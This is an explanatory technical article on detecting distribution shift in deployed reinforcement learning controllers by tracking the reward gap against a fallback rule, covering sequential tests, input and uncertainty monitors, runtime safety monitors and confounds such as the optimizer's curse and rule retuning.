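CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that E. S. Page published in 1954 for continuous inspection. It adds up small deviations, so a modest change that lasts for days can trigger an alarm even if no single day looks alarming. To watch for a shrinking gap, the company first expresses each day's shortfall in standard errors:

z_t = (reference gap − gap measured on day t) ÷ standard error of the daily gap

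It then updates the running sum:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The sum starts at 0, and the company raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k makes the sum drift back towards zero while nothing has changed. A common choice for k is half the change the company wants to catch, measured in standard errors. A second sum, with the sign of z_t reversed, detects a growing gap.

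Suppose the dispatch company now serves 64 similar cities and randomly assigns 32 to each policy every evening. With a standard deviation of 40, the daily gap has a standard error of 10. The reference gap is 20, k is 0.5 and h is 4. In the following invented run, the true gap falls from 20 to 10 after the third day.

| Day | Measured gap | Shortfall, z | Running sum, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | −0.4 | 0 |
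| 2 | 13 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 18 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 15 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| 8 | −2 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 8 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

The sum passes 4 on day 9, six days after the change. According to standard tables for independent, normally distributed data, the average delay for a change of this size is about 8 days, or roughly 270 episodes of each policy. If nothing were wrong, the two sums together would produce a false alarm about every 168 days. Raising the threshold to 5 lengthens the time between false alarms to about 465 days, while the average delay grows only to about 10 days.

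CUSUM is very sensitive to an error in the reference gap. If the company estimates the gap at 25 when it is really 20, the false shortfall of half a standard error exactly cancels the allowance. The sum then no longer drifts back towards zero, and false alarms occur about every four weeks.

### Intervals that stay valid at every look

CUSUM limits how often false alarms happen, but it will produce one eventually. A *confidence sequence* can limit the chance that a false alarm ever happens. A 95 per cent confidence sequence gives an interval for each day, with a 95 per cent chance that all the intervals contain the true gap, whereas an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval has that chance only for any one chosen day. If the company knows the reference gap and raises an alarm only when that gap lies outside the current interval, the chance of a false alarm stays below 5 per cent however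 often anyone looks.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) traces practical versions of this method to a construction based on betting. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, use such a construction to compare two robot policies, and their test, called N-SCORE, is easy to follow. Scale all returns to lie between 0 and 1, and start with an imaginary fund of 1. After one more episode of each policy, with returns r_L and r_S, update the fund:

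new fund = old fund × [1 + ξ × (r_L − r_S)]

The stake ξ is a number between 0 and 1, chosen before the two returns are known. The fund grows when the learned policy earns more than the rule and shrinks when it earns less. If the learned policy is no better than the rule on average, the expected value of the fund can't grow. Ville's inequality then implies that the fund has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. When the fund reaches 20, the tester can stop and conclude that the learned policy is better, with at most a 5 per cent chance of reaching that conclusion wrongly.

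N-SCORE tests which policy is better, whereas a shift monitor has to test whether the gap has moved. The same bet works with a small change. If g₀ is the reference gap on the new scale, the company can bet that the gap has shrunk:

new fund = old fund × [1 + ξ × (g₀ − (r_L − r_S))]

To build a confidence sequence, the company runs two such funds for each possible value of the gap, one betting that the true gap is smaller and the other that it is larger. It rules out a value when either fund reaches 40, which gives each direction a 2.5 per cent error rate. The remaining values form the interval. If the reference gap is itself an estimate, the company can build an interval for it too, split the 5 per cent error rate between the two intervals, and wait until they no longer overlap before warning.

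Suppose returns in the dispatch example lie between 0 and 200, and the gap has fallen from 20 to 10 by the first day of monitoring. With the best fixed stake, about 0.6, a fund that bets on a smaller gap typically reaches 20 after each policy has run for about 195 episodes. A real test has to estimate a good stake from the data, so it would usually take longer.

A later change is harder to detect. If the gap stays at 20 for 300 episodes of each policy before it falls, a fund with the same stake first shrinks to about 0.01, then takes almost 500 more episodes of each to reach 20. A method that reduces its stake while the gap is steady loses less. CUSUM avoids most of the problem because its sum can't fall below zero, so it may well be the better alarm for a service that has run well for months. A confidence sequence is more useful for estimating the current gap because, as *Evidence Sufficiency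 Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) emphasises, it remains valid even if people stop collecting data because of what they have seen.

Long averages cause a similar delay. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a test that tracks a model's average loss since monitoring began and raises an alarm when that average rises too far above its normal level. The test is designed to ignore harmless shifts. If the gap were averaged this way, 30 days with a gap change of −10 after 300 good days would move the average by less than 1 point.

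### Using the rewards within an episode

So far each episode has counted as a single number, its return. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, detect changes much sooner by using the individual rewards, which are correlated and differ in how noisy they are. For a simulated two-legged "cheetah" trained to run, these correlations lasted for hundreds of time steps, and rewards varied far more in some parts of an episode than in others.

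Their method starts with recorded episodes from before the change. From these it estimates the average reward at each time step and the *covariance matrix* Σ, a table of how much each time step's reward varies and how it varies together with every other. The test statistic is a weighted sum of the new rewards X:

s = 1ᵀ Σ⁻¹ X

where 1ᵀ is a row of ones and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. An unusually low s suggests that the rewards have fallen. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each gets a weight of one divided by its variance. If they are correlated, the inverse also corrects for noise that several time steps share.

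If an episode has two uncorrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 10, and a change lowers each by 1, their plain sum falls by 2. The sum has a standard deviation of about 10, so it falls by only 0.2 standard deviations. The weighted statistic gives the noisier reward a weight of 0.01 and the other a weight of 1, so it falls by 1.01. Its standard deviation is about 1, so it falls by about one standard deviation, which is five times as much, and detecting the change takes about 1/25 as many episodes.

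Greenberg and Mannor prove that no test can do better than the weighted test if the rewards are normally distributed and the change lowers all of them equally. Without normality, the weighted test still has at least as much power as a test of the plain average when there are many episodes. For changes that affect only part of an episode, their variant adds up values from only the time steps that look worst after the same correction.

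To control false alarms, they use a *bootstrap*, which creates artificial data by drawing repeatedly from real data:

1. Draw whole episodes at random from the recordings and join them into an artificial run with no change in it.
2. Apply every planned test at every planned time, and note the smallest p-value, the one that looks most like a change.
3. Repeat this many times, and set the alarm threshold so that only 5 per cent of the artificial runs would cross it.

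Drawing whole episodes preserves the correlations within them. The threshold also accounts for checking the data repeatedly, including with several tests at once. It assumes, however, that episodes are independent of each other.

The experiments used three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, running as a cheetah, and walking as a humanoid. After training, Greenberg and Mannor froze each policy and changed something in its environment, such as gravity, body mass or the penalty for using force. Each scenario had 100 test runs of 30 or 50 episodes. When nothing had changed, the tests raised false alarms in close to 5 per cent of runs, as intended.

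The new tests detected an increase in the penalty for force in every run of all three tasks, usually within a few episodes. In every run, they also detected random noise added to the pendulum's actions. CUSUM, Hotelling's test (a standard test for changes in several averages at once) and a test of the plain average rarely detected these changes. The test of the plain average missed even a tripling of the pendulum's penalty. For the cheetah, the conventional tests sometimes did better with the first 100 time steps of one episode than with ten complete episodes, because the later steps added more noise than information.

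The weights can also cause the weighted test to give the wrong result. This happened when the pendulum's pole got longer, because some rewards fell but the most heavily weighted ones rose slightly. A combination of the plain average, Hotelling's test and the partial variant worked in every scenario and always performed close to the best of the three. The method also needs many recorded episodes. The main experiments used 3,000 to 10,000 reference episodes, though 300 were enough to set the false alarm rate reliably for the cheetah.

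Greenberg and Mannor test the rewards of one policy, so applying their method to the gap between two policies would extend it. With paired episodes of equal length, the company could subtract the rule's reward from the learned policy's at each time step, then run the test on the differences, using a covariance matrix estimated from them. This is harder for video sessions, which vary in length and usually aren't paired. The weighted statistic also doesn't measure the gap in return. When the pendulum's pole got shorter, the weighted tests raised an alarm even though the average reward had risen. The company could therefore use the weighted statistic as an early alarm, but it would still need the ordinary gap to measure how much reward it had gained or lost.

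### How much data recent tests save

Every trial on a real robot takes someone's time, so robotics researchers have measured how many trials sequential tests save. STEP, a 2025 test from Snyder and colleagues, compares success rates and requires a maximum number of trials to be set in advance. It spreads the allowed 5 per cent error over all the checks of the results up to that maximum and calculates which results justify stopping at each check. In a simulated block-stacking task where one policy succeeded in 3 per cent of trials and the other never did, STEP needed 225 trials of each policy, about 32 per cent fewer than the 329 needed by the better of two earlier sequential tests.

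One of their experiments tested for distribution shift. A robot used the same policy to clean up a spill in two settings, with different towels and mugs. It succeeded in 80 per cent of trials in one setting and 28 per cent in the other, and the sequential tests detected the difference after 7 to 14 trials in each. Stopping early helps less when the change is smaller. Another policy succeeded in 59 per cent of trials in one setting and 68 per cent in another, and none of the tests detected the difference within 100 trials in each. An ordinary test would need about 445 trials in each setting to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

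N-SCORE also accepts partial credit and continuous returns. In five simulated robot tasks with a budget of 2,000 trials, it needed 598 trials with partial-credit scores, while STEP, which used only success or failure, needed 1,280. Most of that difference came from the richer scores, since an older betting method needed 604 trials with the same scores. On real robots, with a budget of 500 trials, the older method needed 260 and N-SCORE needed 286.

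Savings against a fixed budget also depend on how large the budget was. N-SCORE's savings over the older betting method are more informative, and they varied widely in reinforcement learning. Across seven simulated control tasks, N-SCORE needed 894 episodes to compare one pair of learning methods, while the older method needed 1,758. For a second pair, they needed 2,758 and 2,862 respectively. Nearly all of the saving for the first pair came from one task where the two policies performed similarly but their returns varied a lot.

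STEP and N-SCORE assume independent trials under unchanging conditions, which a robotics laboratory can roughly arrange, but conditions in a live service change with rush hours and weekends. If the true gap is 25 on weekdays and 10 at weekends, a monitor that starts on a Saturday with a reference gap of 20 could raise a false alarm before Monday. The company can avoid this by comparing whole weeks or using a separate reference gap for each day, but either choice leaves less data for each comparison.

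## How does the comparison differ from monitors of inputs and uncertainty?

Comparing rewards shows whether a change has affected the learned policy's lead over the rule, but the rewards take time to arrive. Monitors of inputs and uncertainty can raise an alarm within seconds because they don't need rewards, though the alarm doesn't show whether the change does any harm.

### In what sense is the comparison early?

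In the dispatch example, the gap fell from 20 to 6 while the learned policy was still ahead. A company that measured the gap could have noticed the decline before riders complained and before the rule overtook the policy.

The comparison still detects a shift some time after it happens. A rider who waits fifteen minutes adds to the waiting charge only as those minutes pass, and one long wait is weak evidence of a shift. In the earlier CUSUM example, the alarm came after an average of about 270 episodes of each policy.

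If a rival hires away half the drivers near the airport, the map of free cars at four o'clock looks unusual, and an input monitor could raise an alarm before the software assigns any drivers. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) describes an input monitor that lets the user set a limit on false alarms, and reports that the monitor warned before a failure in every experiment.

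Many unusual inputs are harmless. A festival may produce requests from a park that rarely had any, and the learned policy may handle them well. Some harmful changes leave the inputs looking normal. If the company doubles its charge for waiting, the map looks the same, but the policy now holds requests for too long.

### Three signals for switching to a rule

*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) tested three signals for deciding when to stop trusting a learned policy. The policy was Pensieve, the streaming policy from the Puffer trial, and the software could fall back to the buffer-based rule in the middle of a video.

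**Novelty detection** compares recent observations with those from training:

1. Before each chunk, the software calculates the average and standard deviation of the ten most recent download speeds.
2. It joins the latest five of these pairs into one sample. (For artificial networks, whose speeds varied more, it used 30 pairs.)
3. A *one-class support vector machine*, which has learned a boundary around most of the training samples, classifies the new sample as inside or outside.
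4. After three outside results in a row, the software switches to the rule.

The second signal is disagreement among value estimates. A *value function* predicts how much reward a policy will collect from its current state onwards. Rotman and colleagues trained five neural networks to make this prediction for the same policy, using different random starting parameters. The networks should agree on familiar states, where they had plenty of data, and may disagree on unfamiliar ones. At each step, the software discards the two predictions furthest from the average and measures how far the other three are from their own average, V̄:

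value disagreement = |V₁ − V̄| + |V₂ − V̄| + |V₃ − V̄|

The software switches when the variance of the disagreement over the last five steps stays above a threshold for long enough, so a large but steady disagreement would not trigger a switch.

**Disagreement among actions** uses five complete policies instead, again trained from different starting parameters. Each policy gives a probability for every available bitrate. After discarding two policies in the same way, the software measures how far each remaining policy's probabilities p are from the average probabilities q, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

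KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log[p(a) ÷ q(a)]

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The software adds the three divergences and applies the same kind of variance test.

Neither kind of disagreement uses live rewards. If only the reward mechanism changed, the predictions of all five value networks would stay the same and would all be wrong.

### What happened when the networks changed

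Rotman and colleagues used recordings from a Norwegian 3G network and a Belgian 4G network, plus four artificial sets of connection speeds. They trained Pensieve on each of the six sets and tested it on all of them, which gave six matched pairs and 30 mismatched ones. Pensieve beat the rule in every matched pair, but in the mismatched pairs it usually did worse than the rule and sometimes worse than a policy that picked bitrates at random.

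For a fair comparison of the signals, the thresholds were set so that all three versions earned the same reward in the matched tests. That reward was higher than the rule's but lower than Pensieve's, because the software sometimes switched to the rule when it didn't need to.

In the mismatched tests, all three signals improved Pensieve's worst, average and median results. Novelty detection had the best average and the best worst case, while value disagreement produced the highest single score. Action disagreement did worst overall, and its average was below that of random choice.

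Rotman and colleagues suggest that action disagreement did badly because a video can be streamed well in several ways. One policy might fill the buffer first, while another might start with sharper pictures. Such policies disagree even on familiar connections, so the threshold has to be high to avoid constant switching, and the monitor then misses real problems. The five value networks avoid this because they all evaluate the same policy. This explanation is plausible, but Rotman and colleagues didn't test it separately.

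Novelty detection also took less than eight seconds to train, compared with about four hours for each value network and eight hours for each policy. However, the tests favoured it, because every shift was a change in connection speed, which was what it monitored. The results also come from one learned policy and one video on emulated networks.

### A detector based on random networks

Choosing a few numbers to monitor is harder when observations are images. *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Selby and Staley, 2022) uses *random network distillation*, which measures novelty with two neural networks. The first has random parameters that never change, so it turns each image into an arbitrary but fixed output. The second learns to predict that output on images from training. Its prediction error should be larger on unfamiliar images, so the error serves as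 a novelty score.

After a policy was trained to play the video game Breakout on a black background, the detector was tested on slightly lighter backgrounds. The standard version reacted only to severe changes, so the random network's output was passed through a sine function, sin(βx), where a larger β makes the output vary faster from one image to the next. Small changes in the image then produce larger prediction errors.

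The software tracks the average error with a Kalman filter, which updates an estimate as noisy measurements arrive. When the background had a grey value of 15, the detector would have switched off the policy at step 50. But Selby and Staley report no game scores for the grey background, so the policy may still have been playing well.

### How well do current detectors work?

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, with nine kinds of fault. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) then tested 15 detectors on six simulated tasks, with ten trained policies for each task.

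Both use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen score from after the fault is higher than a randomly chosen score from a normal run. AUROC is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one.

| Detector | What it measures | LunarLander, nine faults | Six tasks, four faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | How far an observation is from the training average | 0.649 | 0.827 |
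| Ensemble disagreement | How much several predictions of the next state differ | 0.720 | 0.864 |
| Time-series features | Patterns in a window of recent observations | 0.839 | 0.898 |
| PEDM | Error in the predicted next state | 0.874 | 0.917 |
| ACTI | How well two models explain a transition, forwards and backwards | not tested | 0.958 |

How well a detector works depends on the fault. On LunarLander, the best detectors scored at least 0.998 for noisy or missing sensor readings, but delayed observations were harder to detect. Each delayed observation is an ordinary one from a few steps earlier, so a detector that checks observations one at a time finds nothing unusual. The dispatch company would have the same difficulty if a phone update made its car positions thirty seconds old.

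Detectors that predict the next state can catch some of these changes. The simpler version of ACTI learns how the state normally changes after each action. It scores how unlikely the latest change was, compares that score with what is normal at that point in an episode, and averages the last 20 results. The backwards model gave no clear advantage, so the researchers recommend this simpler version.

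Averaging 20 scores instead of using a single score raised AUROC by 0.04 in one set of tests, but averaging delays the alarm. Including the action raised AUROC by only 0.01, but it triggered the alarm six steps earlier.

Evaluations can make detectors look much better than they are. Many scores rise during an episode even when nothing is wrong, so researchers who compare scores from after a fault with earlier ones from the same episode may mistake this rise for a detection. Eight of the 15 detectors seemed to find faults in normal runs when evaluated this way. Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each score with one from the same time step of a normal run, which reduced one detector's AUROC on LunarLander from 0.90 to 0.54.

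The results still provide little evidence about harm. For three of the four faults in the larger study, the researchers altered the recorded observations after a normal run finished. The policy never received the altered readings, so its rewards couldn't have changed. A high AUROC on those faults shows that a detector can identify altered data, but a company would need to find out whether such data makes its policy perform worse.

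### How quickly can a safety monitor react?

In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both detection delay and actual failures. A *barrier certificate* is a function that gives every state a danger score of zero or more, with a score of at least 1 outside a safe region. If the expected score never rises from one step to the next, the chance of ever leaving the safe region is at most the starting score. When the function is learned from training data, a distribution shift can make this guarantee false.

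Cao and colleagues' monitor uses the same kind of betting fund as the sequential tests on rewards, but the bets are on the danger score rising from one step to the next. With a constant alarm threshold of 10, the chance of a false alarm in an episode is at most 10 per cent. For a robot arm, they chose a threshold that starts at about 3.7 and rises to 10 over 300 steps. This makes early alarms easier but raises the upper limit on the chance of a false alarm to about 27 per cent.

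The arm performed three household tasks while the researchers introduced faults, such as rotating its movement commands or pushing its hand. In one run with reversed commands, the monitor raised an alarm at step 154, and without intervention the arm left its safe region at step 206. Across 180 faulty runs, stopping the arm at the alarm reduced the number of unsafe runs from 83 to 19. With the constant threshold, 40 became unsafe.

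In several runs, the arm left the safe region within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up for the monitor to detect the failure. Comparing returns would have been even slower, because it would have needed several complete runs. The arm also completed fewer tasks with the stop (10) than without it (12).

An alarm can also be correct even when the system stays safe. In another simulated system, added noise made the certificate false and the monitor raised an alarm in 47 per cent of runs, but none of those runs became unsafe.

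### Finding bad cases before deployment

An input monitor would be more useful if it reacted only to conditions in which the learned policy is likely to do badly. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, built a system called REGUARD that looks for such conditions in advance. It searches for network conditions e with the largest *regret*:

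regret(e) = J(best reference policy; e) − J(learned policy; e)

Regret is the gap with its sign reversed, measured against the best reference policy. Searching for cases with high regret instead of low reward avoids selecting network outages, where every policy fails.

The references for Sage, a learned congestion-control policy, were the hand-written methods BBR, Cubic and NewReno. Sage's average shortfall was 63.8 per cent in the conditions that REGUARD found, compared with 1.7 per cent on ordinary recordings.

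REGUARD also found a weakness in Park, a learned policy that assigns jobs to servers. When many small jobs followed a burst of large ones, Park sent 97 per cent of the small jobs to slow servers while fast ones sat idle. A simple rule that picks the server expected to finish first sent 81 per cent of the small jobs to idle fast servers.

REGUARD then turns these comparisons into rules for live use:

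1. It marks a state as risky if the regret in that run was large and the reference policy did better from that state.
2. It labels the correction as "back off" or "push harder". If the evidence is unclear, it leaves the learned policy alone.
3. It looks for simple thresholds that identify the risky states, such as a small job arriving while a slow server is busy and a fast one has room.
4. In live service, it checks only these thresholds and adjusts the learned policy's action when they match.

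The first set of rules removed 79 to 85 per cent of the shortfall for the three policies tested, and performance on ordinary recordings improved slightly. Retraining the policies on difficult conditions, instead of using the rules, often made them worse on ordinary ones.

The reference policies don't run in live service, so REGUARD can't measure whether the gap has changed there. It searches for weaknesses in a simulator or emulator, and only within the range of conditions that engineers specify. It could miss a weakness if real delays behave differently from simulated ones. It guarantees only that the true worst case is at least as bad as the worst one it finds.

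### Combining the monitors

A company can use an input monitor for speed and the gap to find out whether the change matters.

| Input monitor | Measured gap | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Steady | Neither method has found a shift |
| Alarm | Steady | Conditions are new, but the learned policy has kept its lead; both returns may still have fallen |
| No alarm | Changed | Rewards, transitions or the policy's implementation may have changed, or something other than a shift is responsible |
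| Alarm | Changed | The new conditions are probably affecting the two policies differently |

A streaming service could respond to an input alarm by temporarily using the rule for a larger share of sessions. In the earlier calculation, detecting a 10-point change took about 2,640 sessions in total when the rule handled 5% of them, but about 500 when sessions were split equally between the rule and the learned policy. With 500 sessions a day, the service would detect the change in about a day instead of more than five.

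If the alarm turns out to be harmless and the learned policy is still 20 points ahead, raising the rule's share from 5 to 50 per cent would lose 9 points per session on average. The company should also calculate the gap separately for the periods before and after the alarm, because otherwise too many of the rule's sessions would come from the unusual period after it.

A robot arm that could hurt someone should stop at the first credible alarm rather than wait for a reward comparison. Engineers can investigate afterwards whether the policy was failing.

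### After switching to the rule

If the company switches every session to the rule after an alarm, it may protect customers, but it also ends the live comparison because the learned policy no longer collects rewards. The company can still calculate what the policy would have done, but it can't observe the results.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, describe a similar problem for policies that keep learning. Once a fallback takes over, the action no longer depends on the learned policy, so the policy gets little information about how to improve. They suggest blending the two actions instead:

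action = (1 − λ) × learned action + λ × safe action

The weight λ rises towards 1 as the risk grows and falls again as the risk passes, so control returns gradually. Blending actions can work for a motor's force, but a dispatcher can't send a rider the average of two drivers. The reward from a blended action also can't be attributed to either policy alone, so it can't be used to measure the gap between them.

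An input monitor can keep running after the switch, but a lack of alarms doesn't prove that the learned policy has recovered. The monitor may also keep raising alarms after conditions return to normal. If the company trained it on observations collected under the learned policy, the rule's different placement of drivers could be enough to trigger them. Rotman and colleagues give no separate test for when to switch back.

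A small trial would be the direct way to find out. The company could randomly assign 5 per cent of sessions to the learned policy. With the variation assumed earlier, about 132 of those sessions would be enough to detect a 10-point change. If the policy still earned 66 against the rule's 76, the trial would lower the average across all sessions by half a point.

A dispatch company would have to run the learned policy across the whole city for a few hours, perhaps on quiet nights. But success on a quiet night doesn't show that the policy is ready for Friday evening. If even a few failures would be unacceptable, the company can first test the policy in a simulator updated with data from after the shift.

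## What besides a shift can change the gap?

A company should confirm that a shift has occurred before it replaces its learned policy or looks for the shift's cause. The measured gap can also change because of a *confound*, which is anything other than a distribution shift that affects the gap. Interference between the policies and biased assignment are two confounds that a careful experimental design prevents. Most others come from how the company measured the reference gap, how it scores the policies, or how people have changed either policy since.

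### An optimistic reference gap

Suppose the dispatch company trains ten policies that would each earn 100 per evening on average, and tests each on 64 simulated evenings. Returns have a standard deviation of 40, so each policy's test average has a standard error of 40 ÷ √64 = 5. Some policies will score higher than others by luck, and the company deploys the one with the highest average.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, explain why the company should expect its chosen policy to earn less than estimated. With ten equally good options and normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, which is 7.7 points here. The company therefore estimates about 107.7 for a policy that earns 100. If its estimate of 80 for the rule is accurate, the estimated reference gap is 27.7. When the policy runs in an identical city, the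 gap is 20, and the monitor shows a loss of 7.7 points.

This happens even though each of the ten estimates is unbiased. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best policy, and on average that policy's estimate equals its true return. The winner's true return can't be higher than the best policy's. So on average the winner's estimate is at least as high as its own true return.

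The bias grows with the number of candidates, from 0.56 standard errors for two to 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. It shrinks when the candidates differ in true performance, because luck then has less influence on which one wins. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their original figures, give the bias for three equally spaced options. With a standard error of 5 points, it falls from about 4.3 points when the policies are equally good to 2.7 when they are 5 points apart, and to less than half a point when they are 15 apart. Testing all the candidates on the same simulated evenings also reduces the bias, because easy evenings then raise every estimate together and don't affect the choice.

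Luck can affect a model's place in a ranking. Chatbot Arena, a website, ranks language models by asking people to vote between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that researchers submitted the same model twice without telling the site's operators. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. A developer who published only the better score would have gained 17 points without improving the model.

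The same problem is common in reinforcement learning research, where people often compare many settings of a training method using a few runs of each. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that picking the best setting from ten or fewer runs often makes published results highly optimistic, especially for methods with many settings.

Picking the highest estimate can still be a sensible way to choose a policy. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes choosing an option from forecasting how well it will do, and a monitor needs an accurate forecast. The company can get one by testing the chosen policy again in the training environment, on evenings not used for training or selection. With 1,000 new evenings, the standard error would be about 1.3. If the new reference gap is close to 20, the live gap of 20 gives no reason to suspect a shift.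 The same test corrects a reference gap that was too high because the company measured it on training cases.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends this two-stage approach over reporting the winning score. It cautions that although the second test gives an unbiased estimate for the chosen policy, it doesn't show that this policy is the best candidate. That doesn't matter for monitoring, which concerns only the deployed policy.

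Selection can distort the live gap too. If the company operates in ten cities with a true gap of 20 and a standard error of 5 in each, the smallest measured gap will be about 12.3 on average. A manager who investigates only the city with that gap may be trying to explain a difference that is due to chance. New data from the same city would show whether the gap is really smaller there.

### Training on one measure and scoring on another

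A policy can also lose its lead because the company scores it differently after deployment. In Xia and colleagues' streaming tests, the default reward for each chunk was

reward = bitrate − change in bitrate − 10 × seconds stalled

with bitrates in megabits per second. A live service may care about how the picture looks instead, and the two can differ a lot. Marx, Yan and Winstein (2020), in *Implementing BOLA-BASIC on Puffer*, give the example of a black screen followed by a fast-moving scene. The black chunks are easy to compress, so they are likely to look better than the busy ones and also take up less data. Keeping the black screen at 5 megabits per second instead of 1 would earn a policy 4 extra points per chunk on the bitrate measure, for almost no visible benefit.

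A learned policy that beat the simple rule on bitrate in training could therefore lose to it on picture quality in deployment, as may have happened in part with Pensieve on Puffer. To check, the company can score the learned policy and the rule on both bitrate and picture quality, in training and in deployment. The gaps below are invented for a streaming service.

| Measure | Reference gap | Live gap |
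|---|---|---|
| Bitrate score | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Picture-quality score | −0.20 | −0.21 |

Comparing the bitrate gap in training with the picture-quality gap in deployment would make the learned policy's lead of 0.30 appear to become a deficit of 0.21. Within each row, though, the gap barely changes between training and deployment. The learned policy was already behind on picture quality before deployment, so the company should retrain it with a better reward.

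If the picture-quality gap had instead fallen from 0.20 to −0.21 while the bitrate gap stayed at 0.30, the difference between the two measures couldn't explain the fall. The relationship between bitrate and picture quality might have changed, perhaps because the service now shows more sport.

The full comparison needs the data to calculate both scores, which can take a lot of computing power. On Puffer, 18 processor cores are used only to calculate SSIM, the picture-quality measure. A company without the computing power to do this for every session could score a random sample.

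### Information that only one policy receives

Suppose the nearest-driver rule and the learned policy both estimate pickup times from distance in the training simulator. The live platform also has a traffic service, and an engineer connects it to the rule. The rule's return rises from 80 to 88, so the gap falls from 20 to 12 even though the city has not changed.

A neural network can't use a new input as easily as a rule can, because its designers fix the list of inputs before training. The learned streaming policy in Xia and colleagues' tests received the sizes of upcoming chunks, past download speeds and the buffer level. If a service began to supply picture quality as well, a rule could use it immediately, but someone would have to retrain the network. On Puffer, too, BBA received picture-quality data that Pensieve did not.

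Extra information causes a false change in the gap only if a policy has it in one environment and not the other. Researchers sometimes compare a policy with an *oracle baseline*, which *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes as one that may have information the policy lacks. Such a baseline is hard to beat, but if it has the same advantage before and after deployment, the change in the gap is still informative.

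To check, the company can list every input that each policy receives in each environment and look for differences. It can then run the rule without the traffic data on some live cases. If the gap returns to 20, the extra input caused the change. The company will probably want to keep the better rule for emergencies, but it must use the old rule, without traffic data, for monitoring.

### A rule that has changed

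Engineers often improve a rule when they start to examine it. Suppose they notice that the nearest driver is sometimes very far away, so they change the rule to hold any request with a pickup longer than ten minutes. The rule now earns 90 instead of 80. The learned policy still earns 100, so the gap halves from 20 to 10.

A neglected rule has the most room to improve. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which a "new" algorithm seems far better than DQN, a standard method, at landing a simulated spacecraft. But the DQN code still has settings chosen for a different task, and it does much better after retuning. Luo and colleagues think their cooling policy, which was compared with a tuned rule, would probably have shown larger energy savings against an average building's rule. A manager who measured the reference gap on an untuned system and the live gap on a tuned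 one could mistake the difference for a shift.

The company should keep an exact copy of the rule from the reference measurement. If the current rule and the archived copy produce different returns on the same simulated evenings, the retuning has affected the gap. The company can then either put the archived copy back into the live comparison or measure a new reference gap with the current rule.

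Keeping the code identical isn't always enough. BOLA, the hand-written streaming method that featured in the CausalSim tests, ran into trouble on Puffer even though Marx and colleagues first implemented its simplest version exactly as published. For each available version of the next chunk, BOLA calculates

score = [V × (utility + γp) − buffer level] ÷ chunk size

BOLA sends the version with the highest score. Utility is the service's chosen measure of quality, p is the length of a chunk, and V and γ are settings that balance quality against stalls. As the buffer fills, BOLA moves to larger versions, and when the buffer is full enough, BOLA sends nothing.

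BOLA's designers based utility on chunk size, which is effectively the same as bitrate. Puffer used SSIM in decibels instead. The researchers chose V and γ so that, for a chunk with average sizes and quality, BOLA would move up from the smallest version at 3 seconds of buffer and stop sending at 15 seconds, the most that Puffer's buffer holds. But real chunks differ from the average. In a ten-minute clip, many of the buffer levels for moving up to a larger version were above 15 seconds, so BOLA could never make those moves.

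BOLA's designers suggested three changes:

1. Use the raw SSIM value. Decibels exaggerate the differences between high-quality versions, which pushes the switching points up.
2. Calculate the settings from the highest possible SSIM, 1.0, instead of 0.983, the average for the best available version.
3. When every version has a negative score, send the one with the highest utility. This imitates a pause that BOLA makes on other platforms.

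The first two changes brought most of the switching points below 15 seconds. But in live data from July to November 2020, the new version had only slightly better picture quality and slightly fewer stalls than the old one. Both had better picture quality than BBA but stalled more.

Marx and colleagues think a deeper problem remained. V and γ come from long-term averages, but the relationship between SSIM and chunk size changes from scene to scene. When the buffer is almost empty, BOLA might choose a version of a chunk that is twice as large for only 0.4 decibels more SSIM, and the buffer could run out during the download. They add that commercial players use more elaborate versions of BOLA, so the results don't show how good BOLA is in general.

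If a company measured its reference gap against BOLA with a bitrate-based utility and then ran BOLA on a platform like Puffer, which uses a different utility measure, BOLA could do worse for reasons unrelated to the viewers' connections, and the learned policy would appear to have gained on it. The company could find the new utility measure by comparing the two copies of the code, but it would not see the consequences. Marx and colleagues found the problem by plotting which version BOLA would choose at each buffer level, and a company can do the same for any rule simple enough to plot. A rule that never uses some of its available actions is worth investigating.

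### Updates and overrides

If the learned policy keeps training after deployment, the gap can change because the policy has changed. Helpful updates usually widen the gap, but a bad update can shrink it. Updates can also hide a shift. If the city becomes harder and the policy adapts within a day, the gap may hardly change.

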